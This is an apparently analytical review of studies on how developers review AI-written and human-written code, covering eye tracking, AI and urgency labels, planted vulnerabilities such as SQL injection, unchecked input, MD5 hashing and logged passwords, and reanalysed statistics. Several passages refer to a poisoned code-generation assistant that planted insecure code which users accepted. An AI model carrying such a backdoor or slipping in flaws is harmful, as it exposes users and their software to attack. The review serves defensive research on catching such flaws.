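The setting could have distorted the results in either direction. The engineers were unpaid volunteers with little time, and nobody was going to use their code. One of them, P6, was satisfied with the agent's output but said he wouldn't be in his actual job. But they had all just spent about half an hour talking about security, which should have made them more alert than usual.

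Only two participants caught problems, which is too few to show much about differences between the cohorts. The researchers note that P10 was AI-era and P12 was Pre-AI, and conclude that cohort did not reliably predict who caught problems. Even if both had come from the four people in the AI-era cohort, the probability of that happening by chance would be C(4,2) / C(14,2) = 6/91, or about 0.07.

A better design would help more than larger groups. Researchers could randomly assign engineers to do the same task with or without an agent, interview them afterwards, and record when each person first raises security. If the claim is right, a similar share of each group should raise it, but engineers without an agent should do so while writing the code and those with one should do so later.

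### Prevention before the first prompt

The first prompt also leaves out some of what people do beforehand. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. These developers set limits for the agent before giving it a task and planned the work with it, as well as monitoring it and reviewing the result. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) also found that experienced developers steer agents closely.

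Some of Bappy and colleagues' engineers took similar steps. P9 had removed his agent's permission to write files, and P11 began his session by writing a configuration file for the agent. So some prevention remains, but these measures mostly control how the agent works. P11's file covered code style and error handling, which would not stop an agent from leaving out an access check.

Careful checking may not help much either if people check the wrong thing. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but code with a planted flaw can pass them too. In an earlier interview study, *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024), professionals who mistrusted AI suggestions said they checked them much as they would a colleague's code. The sessions with Gemini CLI suggest that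 such checks may often leave out security.

Agents also run commands and install software, and people need to check these actions too, because their effects may never appear in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents did this more often than others.

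### Secrets that leaked in real projects

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, July 2026) offers some evidence on how well people catch problems in real projects, which a study of 14 short sessions can't show. The researchers examined 4,022 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they become part of a project) made by coding agents. They used two language models to search sensitive files, such as configuration files and scripts, for security problems, including leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys left in the code.

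According to the paper, automated and human review missed 81.1% of the genuine secrets before the changes went in. A poster by Sakib and colleagues reports that 60 of the 74 genuine secrets drew no warning, and that automated tools gave the warnings for the other 14. If each secret is a separate case, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 71% to 88%.

People may have noticed some of the other 60. The poster's chart labels them "silently removed", which could mean that someone deleted the secret without leaving a comment. The 81.1% is therefore good evidence that reviews seldom produce a visible warning, but weaker evidence that reviewers seldom notice secrets.

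The researchers suggest that developers may have become less vigilant, but their study can't test this because it did not compare these projects with ones that don't use agents. People introduced 67.6% of the secrets themselves, so most of these leaks did not come from accepting an agent's bad suggestion.

A leaked secret resembles the fixed encryption key in the experiment by Oh and colleagues, since both are values that should be kept out of the code. But planted flaws are probably harder to catch than these leaks were. Nobody is trying to get an accidental leak past the reviewers, and many access keys have a recognisable format that a scanner can search for. An attacker can choose a flaw that looks like ordinary code and that scanners don't flag.

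The two flaws also require different repairs. Replacing an injectable database query with a secure one removes the flaw. When a password has leaked, the owner has to change it as well as delete it from the code, because older versions of the code still contain it and someone may already have copied it.

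## Attention, AI labels and urgency when developers review code

Project records show what reviewers wrote, but not what they looked at. When Sakib and colleagues found leaked secrets that no reviewer had warned about, they couldn't tell whether the reviewers had read those lines and missed the problem or had never read them. An eye tracker, usually a small device below the screen, can help by recording where a person is looking many times a second.

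When people read, their eyes rest on one spot and then jump to another. Researchers call the rests fixations and the jumps saccades. Readers take in information mainly during fixations, so the total fixation time on a piece of code shows how long someone spent processing it. Short saccades suggest that the person read the code almost word by word, and long ones suggest that they skimmed it.

### A false AI label

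Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used both measures to see whether developers review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. The 32 participants came from 20 organisations in two European countries and had worked in the software industry for an average of seven years. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes for each.

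People had written all of the code, which came from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects. In two of each participant's four files, the researchers falsely labeled one or two pieces as the output of CodeForgeAI, a tool they had made up. They chose these from a set of seven pieces, each 2 to 25 lines long, and showed each piece with the label to some participants and without it to others. Any consistent difference in how people looked at a piece therefore came from the label, not the code.

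People looked at the code for longer when it had the label. The researchers modelled fixation time with a gamma distribution, which suits times because they can't be negative and a few are very long:

fixation time ~ Gamma(α, β)

log α = baseline + person + 0.33·label + piece of code + (label × piece) + order effects

The mean of this distribution is α/β, so adding 0.33 to log α multiplies the expected time by e^0.33 ≈ 1.39, an increase of 39%. The 95% interval for the coefficient is 0.09 to 0.56, which corresponds to about 9% to 75% more time. In this model, the effect can differ between pieces, so 39% is a baseline that may not hold for every piece.

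Developers usually spent about 15 seconds on a six-line piece of code, and the AI label added five seconds (33%). On the longest piece, which had 25 lines, it added 15 seconds (60%). It made almost no difference on very short pieces. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the effect grows with the complexity of the code. That is plausible but less certain than the overall effect, because it depends on comparing seven pieces whose individual estimates have wide intervals.

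The label had no clear effect on the length of saccades, the eye's jumps from one point to another. The coefficient was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, which means the jumps could have been anywhere from about 7% shorter to 11% longer. The researchers take this to mean that people spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly, although many said in interviews that they had been more thorough.

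This is a narrow definition of thoroughness. Someone who reads a function twice has checked it more than someone who reads it once, even if their eyes jump the same distance each time. One developer in the recordings spent about two minutes on one labelled piece of code and later went back to another. It is safer to conclude that people did not read the labelled code more closely, though some may have read it more often.

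Besides naming an author, the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted both the label and the code below it. Of the 14 people who said in interviews that they had used the prompt, five treated it as a requirement that the code had to meet, seven as documentation, and two as both. Those who treated it as a requirement kept looking back and forth between the prompt and the code, which takes time regardless of who wrote the code. The experiment would have needed a version with the same highlighting and description but a human author to show how much of the extra time was due to the mention of AI.

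### What the reviewers were looking for

Twenty of the 32 participants said they applied the same criteria to all of the code. The other 12 adjusted their criteria to the mistakes they expected from an AI. Those who trusted AI more looked for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One test manager trusted AI code more than human code and claimed to pay little attention to AI code unless they had time to spare. But they spent longer on the two files with labelled code than on the two without.

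Neither set of criteria helps much in finding the planted flaws described in the first section, because code with those flaws can look tidy and work correctly on ordinary input. A reviewer could spend 60% more time checking the code's style and logic and still approve it.

The researchers planted several faults in each file to make the reviews realistic. These included missing checks and wrong variables, but few concerned security. The researchers told participants they wouldn't be assessed, and did not score how many faults people found. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prominent label attracts attention, but it can't show whether the extra attention helps people find faults.

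### Looking longer and finding more

An earlier experiment suggests that knowing an AI wrote the code can help with ordinary bugs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 people, most of them students, to check and repair Java code that GitHub Copilot had written and that contained 12 bugs. They told half of them where the code came from. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI had written it.

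The informed group fixed 58% of the bugs (97 of 168 attempts) and the other group fixed 45% (75 of 168). For the difference between the groups, the reported p-value of 0.042 implies a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 26 percentage points. The informed group also had longer fixation times (254 seconds per task, compared with 207).

The extra attention may not explain the difference, because the informed group also seemed to use Copilot more during the repairs (p = 0.093). The bugs were also easier to recognise than most planted flaws. For example, one piece of code gave a lion feathers. All the participants also knew that their job was to find mistakes, which is not how most people approach a suggestion that seems to work.

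Looking longer at a security flaw is a poor sign that a reviewer has found it. *Improving Industrial Cybersecurity Training* (Correia, Pinto-Albuquerque and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eyes of 12 security professionals while they searched five short C++ programs for vulnerabilities. All 12 found the SQL injection, and they looked at the flawed lines for 23 seconds on average. Only two found an out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it. The group looked at those lines for 51 seconds on average, so most of the ten who missed the flaw had probably looked straight at it.

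It's unclear whether successful reviewers looked at the flaws for more or less time than other reviewers. On average, people who missed a flaw looked at the flawed lines for longer than people who found it. The correlation between the number of flaws someone found and their time on those lines was about −0.5, but with 12 people the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.83 to 0.10. However, the paper also describes heatmaps in which successful reviewers spent much more time on the vulnerable parts of most programs. One heatmap is supposed to show people who missed the SQL injection, but according to the paper's table, everyone found it.

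A long look can mean that a reviewer is checking carefully or that they are confused. Someone who knows what SQL injection looks like can recognise it and move on, while someone who has never seen an out-of-bounds write may stare at it without learning anything. Programmers also look longer at untidy code. In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, they reviewed a Java file containing errors of readability and organisation that researchers had introduced, and looked most at misuses of case and of declarations. The insecure lines in the first section are no untidier than the secure ones, so their appearance would not attract a longer look.

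### Whose name is on the code

A plainer label had no detectable effect on reviewers' opinions. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. They randomly assigned a sentence in the description stating whether the author had used AI, and the author's title, which was either Level 1 Engineer or the much more senior Principal Engineer.

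The sentence about AI didn't detectably change how people rated the code or its author. This doesn't contradict the eye-tracking result. The study measured ratings instead of looking time, the researchers didn't highlight the sentence, and almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. The sentence took up much of a short description, but the researchers didn't directly check whether each participant had noticed it.

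People rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure (p = 0.026 for security) when it was attributed to a junior engineer. The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations for the three ratings together, but it means that people's judgments of security depend partly on who they think wrote the code. Some of the reviewers Khojah and colleagues interviewed said they checked code from senior or familiar colleagues less thoroughly.

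This could matter for coding agents, because the name on a pull request may belong to a trusted colleague who barely read the agent's code. The reviewer's confidence in that colleague would then carry over to work the colleague didn't do. Butler and colleagues didn't test this. Three of their four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but they don't report how many people found them. Some participants left no comments even on code with bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment per review.

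### A label that says the fix is urgent

Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effects of Urgency and Reputation in Code Review*, presented an eye-tracking study at a conference in April 2024, and their *An Eye for Trust* (2026) appears to describe the same experiment. The participants were 37 students with an average of six years of programming experience. Each reviewed six patches, or small fixes, for real bugs in a Java program that draws charts. (A sentence and a caption in the paper mention people fixing bugs with help from a peer or from Copilot, but they don't match the rest of the experiment.)

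The researchers varied whether the bug report labeled the patch as high or low priority, and whether it listed the patch's author as a "Senior Developer" at $100 an hour or a "Developer" at $40 an hour. Participants always had ten minutes per patch. They decided whether to accept each patch and rated its quality and trustworthiness. The table shows the main results for priority.

| | High priority | Low priority | p |
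|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the patch | 56% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Answered correctly | 70% | 63% | 0.3 |
| Time spent | 449 s | 406 s | 0.04 |
| Total fixation time | 271 s | 236 s | 0.03 |

People spent about 11% longer on patches with the high-priority label and rated the patches' overall quality higher (p = 0.03). These results are fragile because the researchers compared six measures of performance for each label. Correcting for six comparisons would raise the smallest p-value in the table from 0.03 to 0.18.

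The label may also have changed where people looked. They paid more attention to the unit tests (short programs that check whether code gives the expected results) when a patch was high-priority, and more to the code being changed when it was low-priority. The reported p-value is as low as 0.001, but the test statistic and degrees of freedom printed with it give about 0.1, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

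If the shift is real, it would not help reviewers catch planted flaws, since insecure code can pass its tests. Khojah and colleagues mention an earlier eye-tracking study with a similar result, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch.

About 68% of the students said that urgency did not affect whether they accepted a patch. Acceptance differed by only six percentage points between the urgency labels, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −7 to 19 if half of the 222 reviews had each label. Yabesi and colleagues describe participants as unaware of how much urgency influenced their decisions, but the students may have been right about their decisions even though the label affected their reading.

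The author's seniority had no detectable effect on acceptance, accuracy or time. Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals, who work in a hierarchy every day, are more sensitive to job titles than students. Sample size is another likely reason for the different results. Butler and colleagues had 1,788 reviews, and an effect as small as the one among the Microsoft engineers would be easy to miss with 222.

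### Time pressure

Marking a patch as high priority is a poor substitute for setting a deadline. Reviewers have reason to spend more time on a patch that matters, as these students did, whereas a deadline limits their time. Searches found no experiment that gave people different amounts of time to find security flaws, so the evidence on time pressure is indirect.

Most of the evidence on time pressure comes from software work other than code review. Mantyla, Petersen and colleagues (2014) had 54 people review requirements and write test cases, and found that time pressure made them more efficient at both. The review *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes an experiment on manual testing in which people under pressure were also more efficient but less effective.

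These two results are compatible because efficiency is how much someone achieves per hour, while effectiveness is how much they achieve in total. Suppose a reviewer finds six of ten flaws in an hour, but only four in half an hour. Their efficiency rises from six flaws an hour to eight, but two more flaws reach the product. A manager with a long queue of changes might reasonably accept that for minor bugs, but it is a bad choice for planted flaws because an attacker may need only one.

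The same review covers a software-buying experiment whose results fit the idea of hurried reading. People under time pressure looked at things more briefly and focused on higher-level matters, while those with more time put more effort into details. Planted flaws are usually details, such as a cipher mode or a missing argument.

The times that Correia and colleagues recorded suggest that the harm from a deadline would depend on the flaw. Participants took an average of 91 seconds to find the SQL injection, so a short deadline might do little harm in that case. Ten of the 12 found a cross-site scripting flaw, but they needed 189 seconds on average. Although this flaw is well known, they followed the program in the order it runs and reached the vulnerable part late, so a deadline could easily have stopped them first. More time would probably not have helped much with the out-of-bounds write,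 because the paper mentions no time limit and ten of the 12 finished without finding it.

In practice, the pressure on reviewers may come more from the volume of code than from deadlines. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects remarks from practitioners. One says code generation has become 10 to 25 times faster without a matching increase in review capacity, and another says "the number of reviewers hasn't changed". A third expects human review to become "performative" unless teams add an automated first check. These are opinions, not measurements, but if reviewers do spend up to 60% longer on code with an AI label, a growing share of AI code would lengthen the review queue.

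One engineer in *From Preventive to Reactive* blamed executives who push AI without understanding its vulnerabilities. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether engineers accepted insecure output because of time pressure, the low stakes of a study or the way people work with AI. The same limitation applies to the remarks about haste from developers who used the poisoned assistant.

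### Why trust, looking time and acceptance come apart

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people who review code. Most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. But respondents reported a largely similar range of checks for both, and largely similar technical reasons for stopping a review. Lower trust may therefore make reviewers feel warier without changing how they look for problems.

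People also aren't fully aware of where their attention goes. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the authors' profile pictures, but only 2% reported doing so. An honest answer to a questionnaire about trust can be a poor guide to behaviour. People rating their trust in a tool are also often thinking about whether its code works rather than whether it is secure, as in the survey by Oh and colleagues.

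Looking time is closer to behaviour, but it covers only one of the steps before a reviewer notices a flaw. They have to read the flawed line and also recognise what is wrong with it:

P(noticing) = P(reading the line) × P(recognising the flaw, having read the line)

Suppose 80% of reviewers read the flawed line and 20% of those recognise the flaw, so 16% notice it. A label that gets every reviewer to read the line would raise this only to 20%. Training that gets 60% of readers to recognise the flaw would raise it to 48%, even if nobody looks for longer. The 12 security professionals did look at the right lines for the out-of-bounds write, so their difficulty seems to have been recognising the flaw.

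Reviewers then decide whether to accept the patch. Like the five imagined programmers in the first section, they may approve a patch despite noticing its flaw, perhaps because the fix is urgent, or reject it without noticing the flaw. The students looked at high-priority patches for longer than low-priority ones but accepted both about equally often. That alone doesn't show whether the extra time was wasted. If it helped some students find problems and reassured others, the two effects could cancel out in the acceptance rate.

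## Planted vulnerabilities in ordinary code review

When researchers plant flaws in human-written code, they can tell who noticed them by checking reviewers' comments, whereas the students' decisions to accept or reject a patch in the urgency experiment didn't show who had noticed a problem. Larissa Braz and colleagues ran two online experiments with planted flaws. The first compared a famous flaw with a less recognisable one, and the second compared different instructions to reviewers.

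### A famous flaw and an unfamiliar one

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 people review a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Most of the reviewers were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers said only that they were looking for ways to improve code review.

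Everyone saw almost the same code, but with one of two planted flaws. For 80 people it was SQL injection, with an employee's ID glued into a database query. For the other 66, the program used a number from the user without checking its range, so that a negative number gave the user an unfair benefit. A Python version of this flaw might look like this:

```python
# insecure
days_left = days_left - days_requested
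# secure
if not 0 < days_requested <= days_left:
    raise ValueError("Invalid number of days")
days_left = days_left - days_requested
```

With the insecure version, an employee who requests −5 days of holiday ends up with five more days than before.

Both flaws come from trusting the user's input, and reviewers could find either one from the code they were shown. But textbooks teach SQL injection as a standard attack, and a query built from pieces of text is a well-known sign of it. A subtraction isn't a well-known sign of a flaw, so to find the second one, a reviewer has to consider what happens if the number is negative.

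In the first review, 52 of 80 people (65%) noticed the SQL injection and 14 of 66 (21%) noticed the unchecked number. (The paper's text gives 18% for the unchecked number, which doesn't match its table.) The difference is 44 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29 to 58.

The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in both versions to check whether people were taking the review seriously. In the SQL injection group, 49% found it, compared with 56% of the other group, so laziness does not explain why the second group missed its vulnerability. People who found the bug were not detectably more likely to find the vulnerability. A reviewer can evidently be good at finding mistakes in a program's logic and still miss a security flaw a few lines away.

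The experiment used only one flaw of each kind, so it can't show whether people notice a flaw because it is easy to see or because it is well known. People who found the SQL injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had dealt with it before. The unchecked number might be just as easy to spot if every programming course taught it. The 65% is a poor guide to planted flaws in general, because an attacker has no reason to choose the best-known one.

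Even for SQL injection, the 65% detection rate may be higher than in everyday reviews. Fewer than a third of the 472 people who opened the study's web page were included in the results, and those who stayed were probably more motivated than most. Braz and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which security-focused reviews of web applications with SQL injections were relatively ineffective.

### Turning the odds ratio into detection rates

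Developers were about three times as likely to detect the SQL injection as the unchecked number (65% versus 21%). The paper describes this as "seven times more likely", but seven is the odds ratio.

A detection rate divides the people who found the flaw by everyone who looked. The odds divide them by the people who missed it:

odds for SQL injection = 52 / 28 ≈ 1.86

odds for the unchecked number = 14 / 52 ≈ 0.27

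odds ratio = (52 / 28) / (14 / 52) ≈ 6.90

Each extra person who finds a flaw also reduces the number who miss it, so the odds grow faster than the rate. Odds have no upper limit, but a rate can't exceed 100%, so the 21% rate couldn't increase sevenfold to nearly 150%.

To get a rate from an odds ratio, one also needs the rate in the comparison group. If that group's odds are o, the other group's rate is:

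rate = (odds ratio × o) / (1 + odds ratio × o)

Here 6.90 × 0.269 ≈ 1.86, and 1.86 / 2.86 ≈ 65%. The same odds ratio would mean something quite different with another starting point:

| Rate in the comparison group | Rate with an odds ratio of 6.90 | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 6.5 |
| 21% | 65% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 87% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 97% | 1.2 |

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the detection rates when hardly anyone finds a flaw. Many people found the flaws in these experiments, so reading the odds ratio as "times more likely" greatly exaggerates the difference.

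### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the study was about security and asked about their knowledge and habits. They then revealed that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again.

Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 (46%) now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number, only seven (13%) did. That brought the totals to 65 of 80 (81%) and 21 of 66 (32%), so the warning helped but did not close the gap. (The text gives 40% for the second total, but the counts make it 32%.)

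Some of the improvement could come from looking twice, because no group took a second look without the warning. Nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look, which suggests that looking again did little by itself, although by then people were searching for something else. Most of those who found the SQL injection only on the second look said they had needed the reminder to focus on security.

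A warning can also lead people to the wrong problem. Eight people who never found the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. They thought they had found what the warning was about, so they had no reason to keep searching.

The second experiment gives better evidence about instructions because it assigned them at random before the review. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted flaws: it hashed passwords with MD5, and it wrote the user's email address and readable password to a log file after a database error.

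One group got no security instruction. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instruction and a checklist. The table shows how many people noticed each flaw.

| Group | Password in the log | MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction (33) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
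| Instruction and general checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

The paper's headline figure, that an instruction makes reviewers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, is again an odds ratio. Of the 33 people without an instruction, 8 (24%) noticed at least one of the two flaws, compared with 84 of the 117 people given an instruction (72%). Tripling the rate is still a very large effect for such a small change.

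The effect on the logged password looks even larger, but the baseline is uncertain because it rests on one person in 33 (95% confidence interval about 0.5% to 15%). That person worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive information in logs, so they had in effect received an instruction at work.

People's explanations suggest that the instruction helped reviewers use knowledge they already had but couldn't make up for knowledge they lacked. Among those who missed the logged password without the instruction, nine said they had been focusing on something other than security, the most common reason. Only one person who received the instruction alone gave that reason. Others in that group still overlooked the line or didn't know enough to see the problem, and lack of knowledge was the main reason people gave for missing MD5.

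### Freelancers who reviewed password storage

Security instructions seem to matter about as much when people review code as when they write it. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* (2021), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues asked freelancers to review password-storage code and prompted half of them to think about security. Each of the 44 freelancers saw one piece of code that worked but was insecure, according to *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022).

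The freelancers said they felt responsible for security, but almost half wanted to release the insecure code. Willingness to release code is the closest equivalent in a review to accepting a suggestion. The prompt significantly affected the freelancers' awareness of security.

An earlier experiment by the same group had freelancers write password storage themselves. The slides for Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), *Replication*, show that 5 of 21 people (24%) submitted secure solutions without a prompt, and 15 of 22 (68%) did so with one. The shares of reviewers who noticed at least one flaw in the second Braz experiment were similar, at 24% and 72%. The tasks and measures differed, so the close match is partly luck, but both experiments found that most people did not deal with security until someone mentioned it.

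### Why the checklists added little

The general checklist had 22 questions, which the researchers adapted from OWASP's code review guide. The tailored one had seven, all relevant to the code. Both included questions that pointed towards the planted flaws, and the website warned people who left any question unanswered. If checklists work at all, the tailored one should have worked here, because the researchers wrote it knowing which flaws the code contained.

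Overall, 63% of the people with a checklist noticed MD5, compared with 61% of those who had only the instruction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −16 to 21 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The title *Less is More* is therefore a little too strong. Everyone with a checklist also had the instruction, so the results don't show what a checklist would do by itself. In a team where nobody mentions security, a checklist might help a lot just by reminding reviewers to think about it.

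A checklist can direct reviewers to a line, but they still have to judge it. One participant who missed the MD5 flaw had considered the algorithm and decided it was a good choice. Similarly, some freelancers in the 2025 study accepted MD5 from an assistant despite a notice about insecure suggestions. Four participants who found the flaw complained that the checklist wasn't specific enough.

Checklists seem better suited to flaws that people would recognise if they looked at them. One reviewer had not seen what the program was writing to the log, but went back to check after reading the relevant question on the checklist. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 found it helpful. A few ignored it or read it only after finishing their review, which may have weakened its effect.

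### Which reviewers found the flaws

In the first experiment, reviewers did better if they said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code, or if they had reviewed code often in the past year. In the second, reviewers who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code were also more likely to find the logged password. Years of professional experience made no significant difference in either experiment.

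The first result is more trustworthy because participants described their habits before the researchers revealed that the code was vulnerable. In the second experiment, participants answered after learning which flaws they had missed, and someone who has just missed a logged password may describe their habits more modestly. Neither experiment assigned participants their habits, so good habits may only reflect an interest in security.

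People who spent longer on the second review were also more likely to find the logged password, and people with longer interruptions were less likely to find it. That fits the idea that careful reading helps, but describing a flaw also takes time, so some of the extra time may be a result of finding it.

### Judging code and finishing a task

Reviewers are asked to judge code, whereas programmers with an AI suggestion are usually trying to finish a task. *Write, Read, or Fix?* (Fulton, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much this difference matters, because participants in both situations received code with the same planted flaws.

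The 112 participants were Python programmers recruited from Upwork and university mailing lists. Of these, 37 read encryption code and described what they would change, without being able to run it. Another 40 had to fix the code and could run and test it as often as they liked. The remaining 35 wrote the code from scratch. Each reader and fixer received code with five planted vulnerabilities and six ordinary bugs. The supplied tests caught some of the bugs but none of the vulnerabilities.

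The paper's counts of missed vulnerabilities give these detection rates:

| Planted flaw | Readers who noticed (of 37) | Fixers who noticed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting value for encryption | 18 (49%) | 10 (25%) |
| Fixed salt | 17 (46%) | 4 (10%) |
| Weak method for making a key from a password | 17 (46%) | 3 (8%) |
| Too few rounds in that method | 12 (32%) | 4 (10%) |
| Insecure encryption mode | 11 (30%) | 3 (8%) |
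| All five | 75 of 185 (41%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

The starting value and the salt should both be random. The weak methods and the insecure mode resemble the MD5 and ECB flaws in the first section.

Readers noticed 3.4 times the share of the vulnerabilities that fixers did, a difference of 29 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 10 to 47 points, even if each person's five related results are counted as one. The paper's regression gives a ratio of 1.65, which is hard to reconcile with its counts.

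The fixers found 71% of the ordinary bugs, compared with 64% for the readers, so they were not worse programmers. All 40 fixers began by running the code, and 31 moved on as soon as it ran successfully. Developers using the poisoned code generation tool tended to work the same way.

The fixers were also less likely to repair the flaws they noticed. They correctly repaired 12 of the 24 vulnerabilities they noticed, while the readers proposed a correct repair for 61 of their 75. Overall, the fixers repaired 6% of the planted vulnerabilities, and the readers proposed correct repairs for 33%. The readers' closer attention also led to a few more false alarms. They reported eight problems that were not vulnerabilities in the assigned code, compared with one from the fixers.

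The comparison can't isolate the effect of wanting to finish, because only the fixers could run the code, and a successful run may itself have persuaded them to stop looking. This matters less for AI suggestions, because a programmer who wants to finish a task can nearly always run the code too. Both groups could earn a $5 bonus for finding most of the ordinary bugs, which probably drew attention away from security.

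### What carries over to AI suggestions

Fulton and colleagues suggest treating reading as a rough upper bound on people's ability to develop securely and fixing as a rough lower bound. Most programmers with an AI assistant are probably closer to the fixers. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, only one of the ten people with the code generation tool used its encryption code but replaced the ECB mode. That rate is similar to the fixers' rate, since 3 of 40 noticed an insecure mode.

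Users of AI assistants might notice planted flaws even less often than the fixers did, because the fixers knew that their job included finding faults, whereas someone who accepts a suggestion may have no reason to suspect any. But a suggestion may be only a line or two long, and the person who asked for it knows what it is for. These advantages mostly disappear when a coding agent changes many files at once.

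Familiarity with a flaw may also help reviewers more than programmers. In the first Braz experiment, 65% of reviewers noticed the SQL injection without a warning, but 26 of the 30 developers in the poisoning experiment submitted a query with that flaw. The samples and code differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, many people who would object to such a query in someone else's code could easily write or accept one while focused on getting the right records.

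Differences between conditions don't always carry over from writing code to reviewing it either. The programmers who wrote code from scratch used one of two encryption libraries, and 43% of their working solutions were secure with the older library, compared with 70% with the simpler one. Among readers and fixers, the library made no significant difference. A well-designed library prevents mistakes by making the secure choice easy, which does little to help someone find mistakes in finished code. An AI assistant that suggests secure code by default might similarly help programmers a lot while barely helping reviewers.

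When a programmer accepts a planted flaw, a reviewer may still catch it. Suppose the programmer has a 12% chance of noticing and repairing the flaw, and the reviewer has a 21% chance, which was the share of people who noticed MD5 without a security instruction. If the two chances are independent, the flaw gets past both of them 70% of the time (0.88 × 0.79). Raising the reviewer's chance to 61%, the share who noticed with the instruction, would reduce this to 34% (0.88 × 0.39). In practice the reviewer would probably help less than this, because colleagues often have the same gaps in their knowledge.

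Direct repetitions of these review experiments with AI-written code are hard to find. The nearest comparison is probably *From Preventive to Reactive*, in which two of 14 engineers (14%) caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. That rate is compatible with the 24% of uninstructed reviewers who noticed a flaw in the second Braz experiment, but the tasks and flaws were different. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in code falsely labelled as AI-written, but they measured looking time and did not score whether participants found the faults.

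The size of AI-written changes is another reason for caution. Both Braz experiments showed all the code on one page, and neither change had more than 160 lines. Real changes often span several files, and *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a file's position affects how much attention reviewers give it. In *First Come First Served* (2022), participants reviewed five files with one bug in the first file and another in the last, and some saw the files in reverse order. Researchers could use the same design to test whether file position affects how often reviewers notice planted vulnerabilities. Randomly labeling the code as written by a person or an AI system would also show whether reviewers notice different flaws when they believe a machine wrote it.
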